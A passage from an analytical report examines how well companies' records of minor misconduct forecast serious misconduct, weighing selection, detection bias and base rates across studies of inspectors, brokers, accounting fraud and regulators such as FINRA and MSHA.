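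Many garages were tiny, with an average of about three inspections a day, so the estimates of their leniency contain a lot of chance variation. This makes the garage's influence on an inspector look smaller than it is, so the results don't support attributing a fifth of his leniency to the garage and four-fifths to his character. The chance variation could also help explain why the garage's influence seemed more than three times as strong at large garages, where the estimates are more precise, though Pierce and Snyder suggest formal rules or closer monitoring as the reason.

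Inspectors who did the most tests changed much less than others when they moved, perhaps because they had firmer habits or more influence over their garages. Inspectors also chose where to work, and Pierce and Snyder caution that they can't be certain the garages caused the change. But the study compares each inspector with himself, so lasting differences in honesty between inspectors can't explain the change.

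### Signs from another department

Researchers can also test for an organisational cause by comparing departments that have little to do with each other. *Security Code Violations, Analysts' Forecast Quality, and Corporate Culture* (Pacelli, 2015) tests whether financial firms with more securities violations also employ analysts who make worse profit forecasts. It excludes violations connected with research, so the analysts' own offences could not produce any link.

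Analysts' forecast errors were about 2% to 4% larger at firms whose violations were one standard deviation higher. This remained true for forecasts about companies that had not recently issued shares, where the firm's investment bankers had less reason to pressure the analysts. Forecasts from firms with many violations were also more biased in directions that would please clients, such as being more optimistic about companies that had recently sold new shares. The link between violations and errors was weaker among star-ranked analysts, who had a personal reputation to protect.

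A 2% to 4% difference is small, and a bad forecast is not misconduct. But one dishonest trader probably could not make the analysts in another department less accurate, so a company-wide cause is more likely. That cause could still be the chief executive. The violations were fairly stable from year to year. Between 60% and 70% of the firms in the worst third one year were still there the next, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

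Employees may notice problems in their organisation before regulators do. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch collected 1.1 million ratings that employees of public companies posted on the website Glassdoor between 2008 and 2015. Low ratings predicted SEC fraud enforcement and shareholder lawsuits when employees posted them in the year of the fraud or the year before, but not when they posted them the year after.

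If low ratings reflected a permanently bad culture, the later ratings should have predicted enforcement too. Ji and colleagues think managers who are struggling to hit a target first push their staff harder, which makes the staff unhappy, and then falsify the accounts if they still fall short. On this explanation, the culture is bad for a year or two rather than permanently, so an old record would be a poor guide to future violations even if the same chief executive stayed. But low ratings can have many causes, and some employees may have rated the company low because they suspected fraud.

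Organisations can also get worse without a new leader. According to research cited by Kedia and colleagues, the credit-rating agency Moody's shifted its priorities from accurate ratings towards market share and profit after it went public.

### Rule-breakers and permissive firms choose each other

Permissive companies may also attract and keep people who already break rules. A company with a bad record might hire a chief executive from a similar company because she suits its way of working. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that their results could partly reflect this. It also happens below the executive level, where advisory firms with high misconduct rates hire more offenders from other firms.

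Biggerstaff and colleagues give two explanations for why misconduct was concentrated at companies that had hired a suspected backdater from outside. In their working paper, *Unethical Culture, Suspect CEOs and Corporate Misbehavior*, they take this as a sign that boards find it hard to screen out dishonest candidates they don't know. In the published version, they instead suggest that outsiders have more freedom to reshape a company. Both explanations fit the result and put much of the blame on the person. Under the first, the board could have avoided the problem by checking candidates better, but under the second it would also need to limit what a new chief executive can change.

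Dishonesty can also help people keep their jobs. Pierce and Snyder, in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, found that fraudulent car inspectors stayed in their jobs longer, as did inspectors at fraudulent garages. Customers who want a polluting car to pass give these garages steady business. Over time, such a garage could end up with mostly dishonest staff even if it never taught anyone to cheat.

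Liu (2016) found evidence of both selection and direct influence. Liu measured companies' "corruption culture" from the cultural backgrounds of their key insiders, and companies that scored high were more likely to commit accounting fraud and backdate options. The distinction between person and organisation can be blurred, as it is in this measure, which describes the organisation entirely by the people in it.

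### Why nobody can divide the blame into shares

If misconduct needs both a careless person and a lax organisation, assigning each a share of the responsibility would be misleading. Suppose the yearly risk of accounting fraud is 1% at a strict company, whoever runs it, because its board and auditors prevent a careless chief executive from raising the risk. At a lax company, the risk is 1% under a careful chief executive and 4% under a careless one. Either replacing the careless chief executive or making the lax company strict would remove the extra three percentage points, so the person and the company are each responsible for 100% of the increase.

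Some evidence suggests that both the person and the organisation matter. Company trading bans restrained executives with traffic offences but not those with serious offences. Ji and colleagues found that the link between low ratings and misreporting was stronger where the board was less independent. The balance between person and organisation also seems to vary by offence. A chief executive's private legal record predicted fraud by that executive but not by other insiders, while advisers were more likely to offend when their new coworkers had done so.

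A company's past violations seem to keep some of their value as a warning when the chief executive changes, because they still predicted false accounts when Kedia and colleagues held the chief executive constant. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that value is lost. Doing so would mean comparing how well the same companies' old records predict new violations before and after the chief executive changes. It would be best to use chief executives who died or retired on schedule, because a board that dismisses one over a scandal is probably changing other things too.

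A new chief executive also inherits most of the managers below her. At advisory firms, differences between branch supervisors explained at least as much of the variation in misconduct as differences between firms did, so a company that replaces only its chief executive may keep many of the people who contributed to its record.

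## How much of the link comes from who is being watched?

Whether a bad record is the fault of the chief executive or of the managers below her, it contains only the offences that somebody caught. It therefore depends on two things:

*recorded offences = offences committed × share of offences detected*

If one company has twice as many recorded offences as another, it may have committed twice as many. Or both may have committed the same number, and inspectors, journalists or staff caught twice the share at the first. The record alone can't show which. (The equation leaves out false accusations. That is reasonable for a measured chemical discharge, but less so for a customer complaint, which a firm may settle just to avoid the cost of fighting it.)

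### How extra inspections create repeat offenders

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 factories. At any given time, 30% of them are breaking a rule. Chance alone determines which ones, so no factory is more careless than another. In the first year, inspectors visit 1,000 factories at random and cite the 300 that are breaking a rule. In later years, they visit 30% of the factories that have a citation and 10% of the others.

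| Second year | Factories with a citation | Factories without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factories | 300 | 9,700 |
| Inspections | 90 | 970 |
| New citations | 27 | 291 |
| Share of factories cited | 9% | 3% |
| Share of inspections that find a violation | 30% | 30% |

Over five years, 38% of the cited factories would get another citation, and 14% of the others would get their first. A researcher who had only the citations would report that past offenders are nearly three times as likely to offend as other factories. Matching the factories on size or industry wouldn't remove the gap, because the factories are already identical.

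Counting violations per inspection, as in the last row, would reveal the problem, but only if inspectors are equally thorough on every visit. If they found every violation at factories with a citation and only half elsewhere, the rate per inspection would be 30% at the cited factories and 15% at the others, and past offenders would seem six times as likely as other factories to commit a violation.

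### Who looks harder, and at whom

Regulators often target past offenders, which is sensible if past offenders really are worse. An inspector who returns to a site also expects to find faults and knows where to look. How much wrongdoing is found can depend heavily on the inspector. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, studied American tax audits from 1982 and 1985 and found that differences in examiners' detection rates mattered at least as much as differences between taxpayers in explaining how much evasion they detected.

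Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors and the SEC. This bears on the finding by Kedia and colleagues that violations such as product recalls predict false accounts. SEC officials told Kedia and colleagues that the SEC did not use a database of other agencies' violations, which suggests that it was not singling out companies with recalls. But an industry regulator or reporter who has just dealt with a company's recall may well look harder at the company's other statements and then pass the SEC a case. An AI developer with a history of late reports may likewise have more outsiders checking its next report.

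Large companies attract more attention whatever their record, partly because lawyers can expect more money from suing them. Political connections can have the opposite effect. *Cheating in China*, by Li, Makaew and Winton, found that companies based in the birth city of the Chinese securities regulator's chair or vice-chair faced fewer enforcement actions between 1990 and 2010. When the researchers estimated offending and detection separately, these companies seemed to commit more fraud but were caught so much less often that their records looked better. Wang (2005) points out in *Securities Fraud* that a factor can affect offending and detection in opposite directions, which hides its effect in data on detected fraud.

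Researchers' data add further distortions. The SEC can take years to bring a case, so a company's most recent years tend to look cleaner than they were. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* examines four widely used databases and finds that they omit some cases and sometimes date the first public news of misconduct too late. That error could make an investigation that followed the news appear to have come before it.

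### When getting caught makes a record look better

After an investigation, a company may reform or get better at hiding violations. Either change reduces its later recorded offences, which can make past offending look like a weaker warning than it is. If a cited factory breaks the rules twice as often as its neighbours but learns to conceal half of its violations, inspectors who check all the factories equally will cite it as often as them.

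Companies could realistically hide violations instead of reforming. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that companies in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check. Hiding and reform can look the same in a list of violations, but an observer would want to treat them very differently because only reform makes a company safer.

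Detection bias can therefore exaggerate the link between minor and serious misconduct if past offenders get extra scrutiny, or understate it if they conceal their misconduct. Knowing how much misconduct normally goes undetected helps in judging which effect matters more.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest American auditing firms until late 2001, when the accounting scandal at its client Enron destroyed its reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to search the old accounts for problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this scrutiny to estimate how much fraud people normally miss.

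They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the companies could not have improved their behavior in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

The estimate is valid only if Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and the extra scrutiny exposed all of their misconduct. In that case, the rate of exposed misconduct at Andersen's clients is the true rate, and dividing the other companies' rate of exposed misconduct by it gives the share that people normally detect. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's totals and ratios.

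| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients exposed (of 353) | Other companies exposed (of 2,404) | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Restatement for more than a clerical error | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| Securities-fraud lawsuit by shareholders | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement release | 13 | 46 | 52% |

This is close to a real version of the factory example. About 14% of the former Andersen clients had a misstatement exposed, compared with 5% of the others. Before the collapse, the two groups had looked similar on eight measures of fraud risk and detected misconduct. Someone who didn't know about the extra scrutiny would have concluded that Andersen's clients misstated their accounts almost three times as often.

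Dyck and colleagues prefer the estimates based on auditors and restatements, because new auditors were unlikely to uncover things like price-fixing, which can also lead to shareholder lawsuits. Together, these two estimates imply that people detect about a third of corporate fraud (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year from 1998 to early 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by a third gives the paper's main estimate, that about 10% of large companies are committing securities fraud at any time (7% to 14%). Using the 47% detection rate from the lawsuits would give about 7%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since companies settle nearly all of these lawsuits before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

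The restatement estimate stays between 30% and 40% when the researchers drop any one of several industries or regions. But the estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is based on only 21 cases and doubles to 59% without communications and transport companies. In 2004–2006, after the panic had passed, the former Andersen clients no longer clearly had more misconduct exposed than others, which suggests that they weren't simply worse companies.

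Dyck and colleagues argue that the share of misconduct that is normally detected is probably even lower than their estimate, because the new auditors won't have found everything. But the estimate could also be too low if nervous new auditors insisted on restating judgements that most auditors would have accepted, or if lawyers sued some companies mainly because of Andersen's name.

### How much could scrutiny explain?

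The Andersen study gives a rough limit on how much difference extra scrutiny could make, though it doesn't show whether people catch a larger share of the offences by companies with past violations. If people normally detect a third of frauds, closer attention can at most triple the recorded rate, because they would then be detecting every fraud. A larger gap between companies with and without past violations would have to include some real difference in conduct, unless many of the accusations are false.

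Slightly closer scrutiny could explain a small gap in enforcement. Kedia and colleagues found that SEC enforcement was 25% more likely at companies with worse compliance records. If people normally detect a third of frauds, detecting about 42% at those companies would produce the whole difference, even if fraud were no more common there.

The limit depends on the estimate of how much misconduct is detected. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zakolyukina that used a model of chief executives' incentives to estimate that only 6% of accounting manipulation is detected. If that is right, scrutiny could in principle multiply the recorded rate by more than 16.

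Undetected fraud also affects the comparison groups. If 10% of large companies are committing fraud and a third of those are caught, about 7% of the companies with no recorded fraud are committing it too. That would be seven or eight of the 109 companies that Davidson and colleagues used for comparison. If the chief executives of those seven or eight resembled the ones who got caught, the true link between legal records and fraud is slightly stronger than the measured one.

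### Estimating offending and detection separately

Some researchers try to estimate the chance of offending and the chance of detection from the same set of records. Feinstein set out an early version of this approach in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). Applied to corporate fraud, it works roughly like this:

1. One equation gives the chance that a company commits fraud, based on features such as its size, profits and debts.
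2. Another gives the chance that somebody detects the fraud, if there is one.
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a recorded fraud. The model treats every other company as either honest or uncaught.
4. A computer searches for the version of both equations that best fits the actual records.

Different combinations of offending and detection rates can produce the same recorded rate. If 2% of companies have a recorded fraud, perhaps 4% commit fraud and half of those get caught, or perhaps 20% commit it and a tenth get caught. Researchers therefore look for something that affects detection but not offending.

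Feinstein's tax study compared examiners to estimate how much evasion they missed. If one examiner finds much more evasion than a colleague who handles similar returns, the first is probably better at detecting it. Feinstein estimated that the average examiner detected about half of the evasion, but he urges caution about that figure. The method would give wrong results if the best examiners tended to get the most dishonest taxpayers, and comparing examiners can't by itself reveal evasion that all of them miss.

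For companies, researchers use surprises that occur after the fraud has begun. Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme, partly because investors changed how closely they monitored companies. Li and colleagues used the same method in China with four kinds of surprise: a wave of lawsuits in the industry, a very poor share return, unusually volatile prices, and unusually heavy trading. A manager can't foresee these when deciding whether to cheat, but each may prompt someone to investigate.

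The model's weak point is that it treats these surprises as outside events that only affect detection, when hidden fraud can help cause some of them. A company that has been inflating its profits is more likely to disappoint investors and see its share price collapse, because it can run out of ways to keep inflating them.

*A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) tested a model of this type, Wang's 2013 model, on simulated data where the right answer was known. The model was very accurate when its equations had the correct form, but its estimates were badly wrong when it assumed straight lines and the true relationships were curved.

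They then tried a more cautious approach on 25,889 company-years from 2004 to 2010, of which about 0.5% had led to an SEC enforcement release. They stated their assumptions about scrutiny, rather than estimating it from the records, and checked how the results changed under different assumptions. They first assumed that the chance of getting caught depended on the year, on press coverage, and on whether whistleblowers in the industry could earn a reward. Under those assumptions, companies with more cash seemed less likely to cheat, and companies with higher income seemed more likely to. When they also assumed that cash makes misconduct easier to hide and that high income attracts the SEC's attention, both patterns reversed for the company they used as an illustration.

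The estimate of how many companies were cheating overall varied less between the two versions. Both put it at no more than 15%, but both also assumed that the SEC catches 30% of cheating on average. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain limited information and that the rest has to come from assumptions.

Their result is a warning for research on minor misconduct. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hahn and colleagues included a company's earlier minor violations in their models. If someone added them, the answer could depend on the same kind of assumption. Past offenders would look worse if the researcher assumed they receive ordinary scrutiny, and might look no worse than others if the researcher assumed they receive much more. Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for studies of restatements in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and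 Detecting Misstatements*.

### Which findings hold up

Studies that match caught offenders with companies that have no recorded offence are the most exposed to detection bias. Choi and colleagues' study of securities-law breaches is the weakest of these. Its main result is a count of ten companies against three, so a few extra SEC investigations could account for the whole difference.

Davidson and colleagues' matched study of executives' legal records has the same basic weakness, but extra scrutiny is a less plausible explanation for its findings. The researchers needed expensive background checks to find the executives' convictions, so probably few whistleblowers or SEC staff knew about a chief executive's speeding tickets. People who attract police attention might also attract journalists, but controlling for press coverage made little difference.

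Davidson and colleagues also have two results that avoid much of the problem. One compares CEOs and CFOs at the same companies, so it can't depend on which companies the SEC caught, though it does depend on whom the SEC blamed. The other, about narrowly met profit forecasts, doesn't depend on the SEC at all. The link between legal records and misreporting therefore probably reflects a real difference between executives, though its size is uncertain and most of the evidence comes from the more serious records.

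The link between regulatory violations and false accounts is harder to defend. Kedia and colleagues had a far larger sample, but the differences they found are so small that a little extra scrutiny could produce them. An investor can still use the result to predict whether the SEC is likely to act, because the prediction holds whether the cause is worse conduct or closer scrutiny. The result is much weaker evidence that a company's accounts are false.

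Closer scrutiny is a weaker explanation for the evidence on financial advisers. Past offenders are about five times as likely as the average adviser to have new misconduct recorded. When Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, past offenders were still about four times as likely, and a stricter local regulator or a more vigilant employer can't explain that gap. A firm may still watch an adviser more closely after an offence, but many offences come to light because customers complain, and many customers don't know that the public register exists. If people normally detect one offence in ten, they would have to detect five in ten by past offenders for scrutiny alone to explain the fivefold gap, and four in ten to explain the fourfold one. Scrutiny probably explains some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

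Selective scrutiny is even less likely to explain the link when checks don't depend on past conduct. American factories must measure and report their own water pollution, and their past violations still predicted later ones, though false reporting and slow repairs could explain part of this. Federal inspectors must visit every mine, but citations did not predict more injuries, possibly because they prompted mines to fix the problems. OSHA's random inspections also avoid selective scrutiny, but they show that inspections prevent injuries, not that past violations predict them.

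Deaths at work are the outcome least affected by who is watching. At American coal mines, earlier serious injuries predicted deaths even after adjusting for the mine's size and type, but a count of all injuries did not. The findings hardest to explain by differences in scrutiny are mostly about repeated offences of a similar kind, or serious injuries that come before deaths. There is weaker support for the claim that small breaches in one area predict serious misconduct in another, because the main company-level evidence is small differences between records that depend partly on who was watching.

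## How well does a record forecast what one firm will do?

An investor deciding whether to buy shares in one company wants to know how likely that company is to commit fraud. Companies with records offend more often than others, but the likelihood for one company also depends on how common fraud is and how many honest companies have a record.

### From a group difference to one company

In the study of executives' private offences, about 20% of the chief executives at fraud companies had a legal record, compared with about 4.5% at the matched companies. A record was therefore 4.4 times as common among the offenders, which is its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of fraud by this ratio gives the new odds:

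*odds of fraud after seeing the record = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

A record that multiplies the odds by 4.4 raises a 1% risk (odds of 1 to 99) to about 4% (4.4 to 99), and a 10% risk (1 to 9) to about 33% (4.4 to 9). Dyck and colleagues estimate a risk of roughly 10% for large companies once they allow for undetected fraud.

About 80% of the chief executives at fraud companies had no record, compared with 95.5% at the matched companies, so the likelihood ratio for having no record is 0.84. The ratio for minor offences alone is about 2, because ten chief executives at fraud companies had traffic convictions but nothing worse, compared with five at the matched companies.

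| What the investor learns about the chief executive | Likelihood ratio | New risk if it was 1% | New risk if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a legal record of any kind | 4.4 | 4% | 33% |
| Has only minor offences | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| Has no record | 0.84 | 0.8% | 8.5% |

A clean record barely changes the forecast, because most of the offenders also had clean records. If instead 80% of them had a record of misconduct, compared with 20% of other executives, a clean record would cut a 10% risk to below 3%.

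A company's clean record is also weak evidence if it covers only recent years. In the data behind *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), only 30% of corporate fraud cases came to light in the year they happened. The researchers assumed a company was honest only if it had gone at least eight years without a fraud finding.

The percentages in the table are only illustrative. Only five executives in the comparison group had a record, so the data are consistent with a likelihood ratio anywhere from about 1.7 to 11. With a ratio of 11, a record would raise a 1% risk to 10%. If the 18% rate of infractions in Dey's larger search is normal, the ratio is only about 1.1, and a record would barely change the investor's estimate of the risk.

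The ratio comes from companies matched on size, debt and other traits, so it measures what a record adds among similar companies, and the investor would have to start from the risk for companies of that kind. Applying the ratio to a 10% risk that includes undetected fraud also assumes that executives who get away with fraud have records as often as those the SEC catches.

### Why a good test can give bad forecasts

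A chief executive's record forecasts fraud much less reliably when fraud is rare. In Davidson and colleagues' sample, where half the companies were fraud companies, 81% of the chief executives with a record ran one. Among companies with a 1% risk of fraud, only about 4% of those led by a chief executive with a record would be fraud companies.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the general formula, which statisticians have known for decades:

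*share of flagged companies that offend = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)*

Here *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of offenders that the test flags, and *f* is the share of non-offenders that it flags. Even if *h* and *f* stay the same from one group of companies to another, the result changes with *b*. A test that researchers have tried only on a sample of half offenders and half non-offenders may therefore perform much worse when a regulator applies it to every company in the country.

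A statistically significant difference between two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be too small to help forecast what one firm will do. In a large enough sample, even a tiny difference will be significant. To find out whether a record makes a useful forecast, researchers have to count how many firms it correctly flags as future violators and how many it flags wrongly.

### Forecasting which brokers will harm customers

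In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), the FINRA economists Qureshi and Sokobin used information on FINRA's public register to predict which American stockbrokers would harm a customer in the following year. They defined harm as a complaint that ended in an award or in a settlement above $10,000 (later $15,000). The data cover 181,133 brokers from 2000 to 2013, or about a million broker-years, and include 2,656 cases of harm.

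The register helps to separate riskier brokers from safer ones. Past awards and settlements, disciplinary events, criminal events and unpaid debts all predicted harm. The fifth of broker-years with the highest predicted risk contained 55.5% of the cases of harm, compared with 3.8% in the fifth with the lowest.

A record is much less useful for predicting which brokers will do harm. When Qureshi and Sokobin flagged everyone with above-average predicted risk, they caught 1,889 of the 2,656 cases of customer harm (71%). They also flagged 334,126 broker-years in which no harm followed, or about 177 false alarms for each case they caught. A flagged broker had roughly a 0.6% chance of harming a customer the next year, compared with 0.1% for a broker who wasn't flagged.

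An investor might still reasonably avoid all the flagged brokers, because there are plenty of others. But a regulator who suspended them all would punish 177 people for every one who was about to do harm.

The researchers also set aside a tenth of the brokers at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and tested it on those they had set aside. Across 200 such tests, it identified 70.9% of the cases on average, almost the same as before. But the brokers they set aside came from the same years as the others, so the tests don't show whether a model fitted to one period works in the next.

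A model can look much more accurate when it is tested on a random split of the data than when it is tested on later data. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) tested a model for detecting money laundering in cryptocurrency. When the researchers split their data at random, 82% of the top 1% of alerts were correct. When they trained the model on earlier data and tested it on later data, only 43% were correct. Laundering methods may change faster than brokers' habits do, but any forecast has to predict later events from earlier data.

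The broker model also draws on more than misconduct records, since it includes the broker's sex, years in the job and number of past employers, all of which predicted harm. Adding data on harm done by the broker's coworkers raised the share of cases caught to 74% and slightly reduced false alarms. These data helped more than any single type of disclosure about the broker's own money troubles or discipline, probably because nearly all brokers have coworkers, while most have no disclosure of a given type.

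SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that provides expert witnesses, objects that the study left out 85% of all brokers, including those most likely to have committed misconduct. The sample covers only brokers who first registered in 2000 or later and who probably deal with the public. Including more of the worst offenders would raise the base rate and reduce the number of false alarms per hit.

### Forecasting accounting fraud

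Accounting fraud is also rare, and researchers have tried to predict it with much more detailed data. In 2020 Bao, Ke and colleagues published a machine-learning model in the *Journal of Accounting Research* that used 28 items from each company's accounts. They left out predictors such as an executive's personal behaviour so that anyone could apply the model cheaply to any listed company, as they explain in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). The model therefore can't test whether minor misconduct predicts fraud, but its results show how hard fraud is to forecast.

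For each year from 2003 to 2008, the model flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores, about 60 a year. Sixteen of these flags (4.5%) were followed by an SEC enforcement release covering that company and year, compared with a base rate of 0.7%.

Some of that success came from a flaw in the data. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 fraud cases had two identification numbers each, so one part of a long fraud could be in the training data and another part in the test data. The model could then score a hit by recognising a company from the training data. Ten of the 16 hits involved these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original identification numbers, the model had nine hits.

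Bao, Ke and colleagues disputed the criticism in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, but in 2022 they published a correction acknowledging an error that had overstated the model's performance. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, reports that their corrected count was ten hits, compared with eight for an older model that uses only seven variables, and argues that the journal should retract the paper and publish a corrected version. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, reports that the journal closed an inquiry in 2023 without finding misconduct, and complains that the inquiry never examined how the error arose.

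This table compares the forecasts. The false alarms for the accounting models are calculated from the percentages that Walker gives.

| Forecast | Base rate | Share of flags that were right | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers with above-average predicted risk | 0.26% | 0.6% | 177 |
| Accounting fraud, machine-learning model as published | 0.7% | 4.5% | 21 |
| The same model after Walker's correction | 0.7% | 2.5% | 39 |
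| Accounting fraud, older seven-variable model | 0.7% | 2.6% | 37 |

The accounting models seem more accurate partly because they flagged only the top 1% of companies, while the broker model flagged a third of all broker-years. Flagging fewer companies reduces false alarms but misses more frauds.

Another limit, Gow points out, is that the model predicts SEC enforcement releases, not fraud itself. Bao and colleagues ended their tests in 2008 because the SEC began to pursue fewer accounting cases around 2009. A model trained on a regulator's decisions can stop working when the regulator's priorities change, even if companies behave as they did before.

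### Newer models

*EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI language models could spot fraud in the annual reports of Japanese companies. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fraudulent report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best language model scored 0.73. A random forest, an older machine-learning method, scored 0.75 after being trained on similar reports. Much stronger language models have come out since, and the best of them would probably score above 0.73.

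Just over half of the test reports were fraudulent. A model with a score of 0.75 could flag about two-thirds of the fraudulent reports and one-third of the honest ones, so about 70% of its flags in this test would be correct. But Sugiura and colleagues found only 668 fraud-related corrections in a decade when Japanese companies filed about 41,700 annual reports, a rate of 1.6%. At that rate, about 3% of the model's flags would be correct.

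Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditFraudBench* that language models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families struggled to analyse fraudulent accounts. However, some tasks gave the models the corrected accounts or details from the SEC's case, which become available only after a fraud comes to light. The results measure how well the models understand a known fraud, so they are weak evidence about forecasting.

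None of these accounting models uses a company's earlier fines, late filings or safety violations. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding them would produce more hits or fewer false alarms on companies the model had not seen. The small differences that Kedia and colleagues found suggest any improvement would be modest.

### Regulators that act on records

A weak forecast can still be worth acting on if a false alarm does little harm. An extra inspection may be reasonable when the risk is 4%, but closing the company would not be. Three American authorities have used records in different ways, with different consequences for the companies they single out.

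The Justice Department considers a company's record when it decides how to handle a new offence. In September 2022 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to look at a company's whole history of misconduct, but to give less weight to criminal cases more than ten years old and civil or regulatory cases more than five years old. She also discouraged repeated deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with the same company. The department's Criminal Division revised its corporate enforcement policy in May 2025, so current practice may differ.

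Discounting old cases fits the evidence on financial advisers, whose extra risk shrinks over the years after an offence. But prosecutors apply the policy only once a company has offended again, so it can't identify repeat offenders in advance. It could still deter repeat offences, though no published study seems to have tested whether it did.

FINRA tries to act earlier. Its Rule 4111 lets it require a brokerage firm with a bad record to deposit money in a restricted account, and lets it limit the firm's business. *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026), a FINRA decision, explains how FINRA selects these firms. Each year, staff count six things, including regulatory penalties, customer settlements of at least $15,000, and brokers who used to work at expelled firms, and divide each count by the number of people registered at the firm.

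A firm moves to a closer review if at least two of these rates reach the limits for firms of its size and it has had at least two events in five years. At least one of the high rates must involve resolved cases or links to expelled firms, so pending accusations alone are not enough. For a firm with 10 to 19 registered people, the limit for resolved cases against them is one for every five people. Adjusting for size keeps large companies from being singled out just because they have longer records, as they nearly always do.

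FINRA's staff then check for false alarms, such as two events that concern the same customer and the same dispute. A firm that qualifies for the first time can also escape by dismissing enough staff to get below the limits. This may protect the firm's customers, but if the dismissed brokers find jobs at other firms, those firms' customers face the risk instead.

Reid & Rudiger had three resolved cases and four pending ones, and FINRA demanded a deposit of $133,000. The firm argued that FINRA had misapplied the rule and that the deposit would cause it hardship. A hearing officer upheld FINRA's decision in June 2026.

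Before adopting the rule, FINRA checked which firms the rule would have caught in earlier years. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) reports that 180 firms would have met the initial criteria at least once between 2013 and 2017. Those firms went on to have 2,995 new events by the end of 2019. They had about 6 to 20 times as many new events per registered person as other firms of the same size.

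This link is stronger than most in the research on companies. But these are averages, and a few terrible firms could account for most of the new events. The notice doesn't give the number of the 180 that had none, which is needed to count the false alarms. The new events were also of the same kinds as the old ones, so the check shows repeat offending, not small breaches leading to worse ones. Some of the gap may come from closer scrutiny because, as Honigsberg and Jacob note, regulators use brokers' disciplinary records to decide which firms to inspect.

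There is even less evidence on whether the rule prevents harm. FINRA has been able to mark restricted firms on its public register since June 2023. *Despite Rule Change Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen) reports that a later search of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones found none with the mark. FINRA declined to say whether it had restricted any. It now uses the rule, as the Reid & Rudiger case shows, but there seems to be no published comparison of outcomes at restricted firms and at similar firms that narrowly avoided restriction.

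The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine regulator, has a harsher power. Once it notifies a mine that it has a "pattern of violations", inspectors who find another serious violation must order miners out of the affected area until the mine fixes the violation. Flagging a safe mine by mistake can therefore be expensive for the mine, but missing a dangerous one can leave miners at risk.

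For decades MSHA had this power but never successfully used it. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) attributes this partly to a lack of leadership. MSHA took 13 years to write the regulations, and then required itself to wait until mines' appeals were finished before acting, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA's pattern-of-violations program not working*. The auditors also found that MSHA's criteria for choosing mines were too complex and had no good rationale. MSHA issued its first notices in 2011 and simplified the rules in 2013.

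The audit followed an accident that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010. A computer error had kept MSHA from warning the mine that it might have a pattern of violations, according to EHS Today's *Labor Inspector General*. This case alone does not establish that the mine's record predicted the disaster or that a warning would have prevented it. People looked closely at the record because of the disaster, and we would need to know how many other mines had records as bad and no disaster to judge how well the record forecast it.

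The research on mines gives some reason to doubt that a firm's record forecasts its conduct, since mines with more citations did not go on to have more injuries. If that was because the citations prompted improvements, they worked as enforcement even though they did not predict injuries. MSHA imposed more than $1 billion in penalties between 2000 and 2017 without evaluating whether they deterred unsafe operation, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine* (2019).

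## What lapses have AI developers committed, and how do they compare?

Researchers who study mines or brokers can count citations or settlements in official records. Nobody keeps such records for AI developers, so outsiders have to rely on company posts, press reports and lawsuits, which cover only what somebody noticed and chose to reveal.

### What developers promise, and what the law requires

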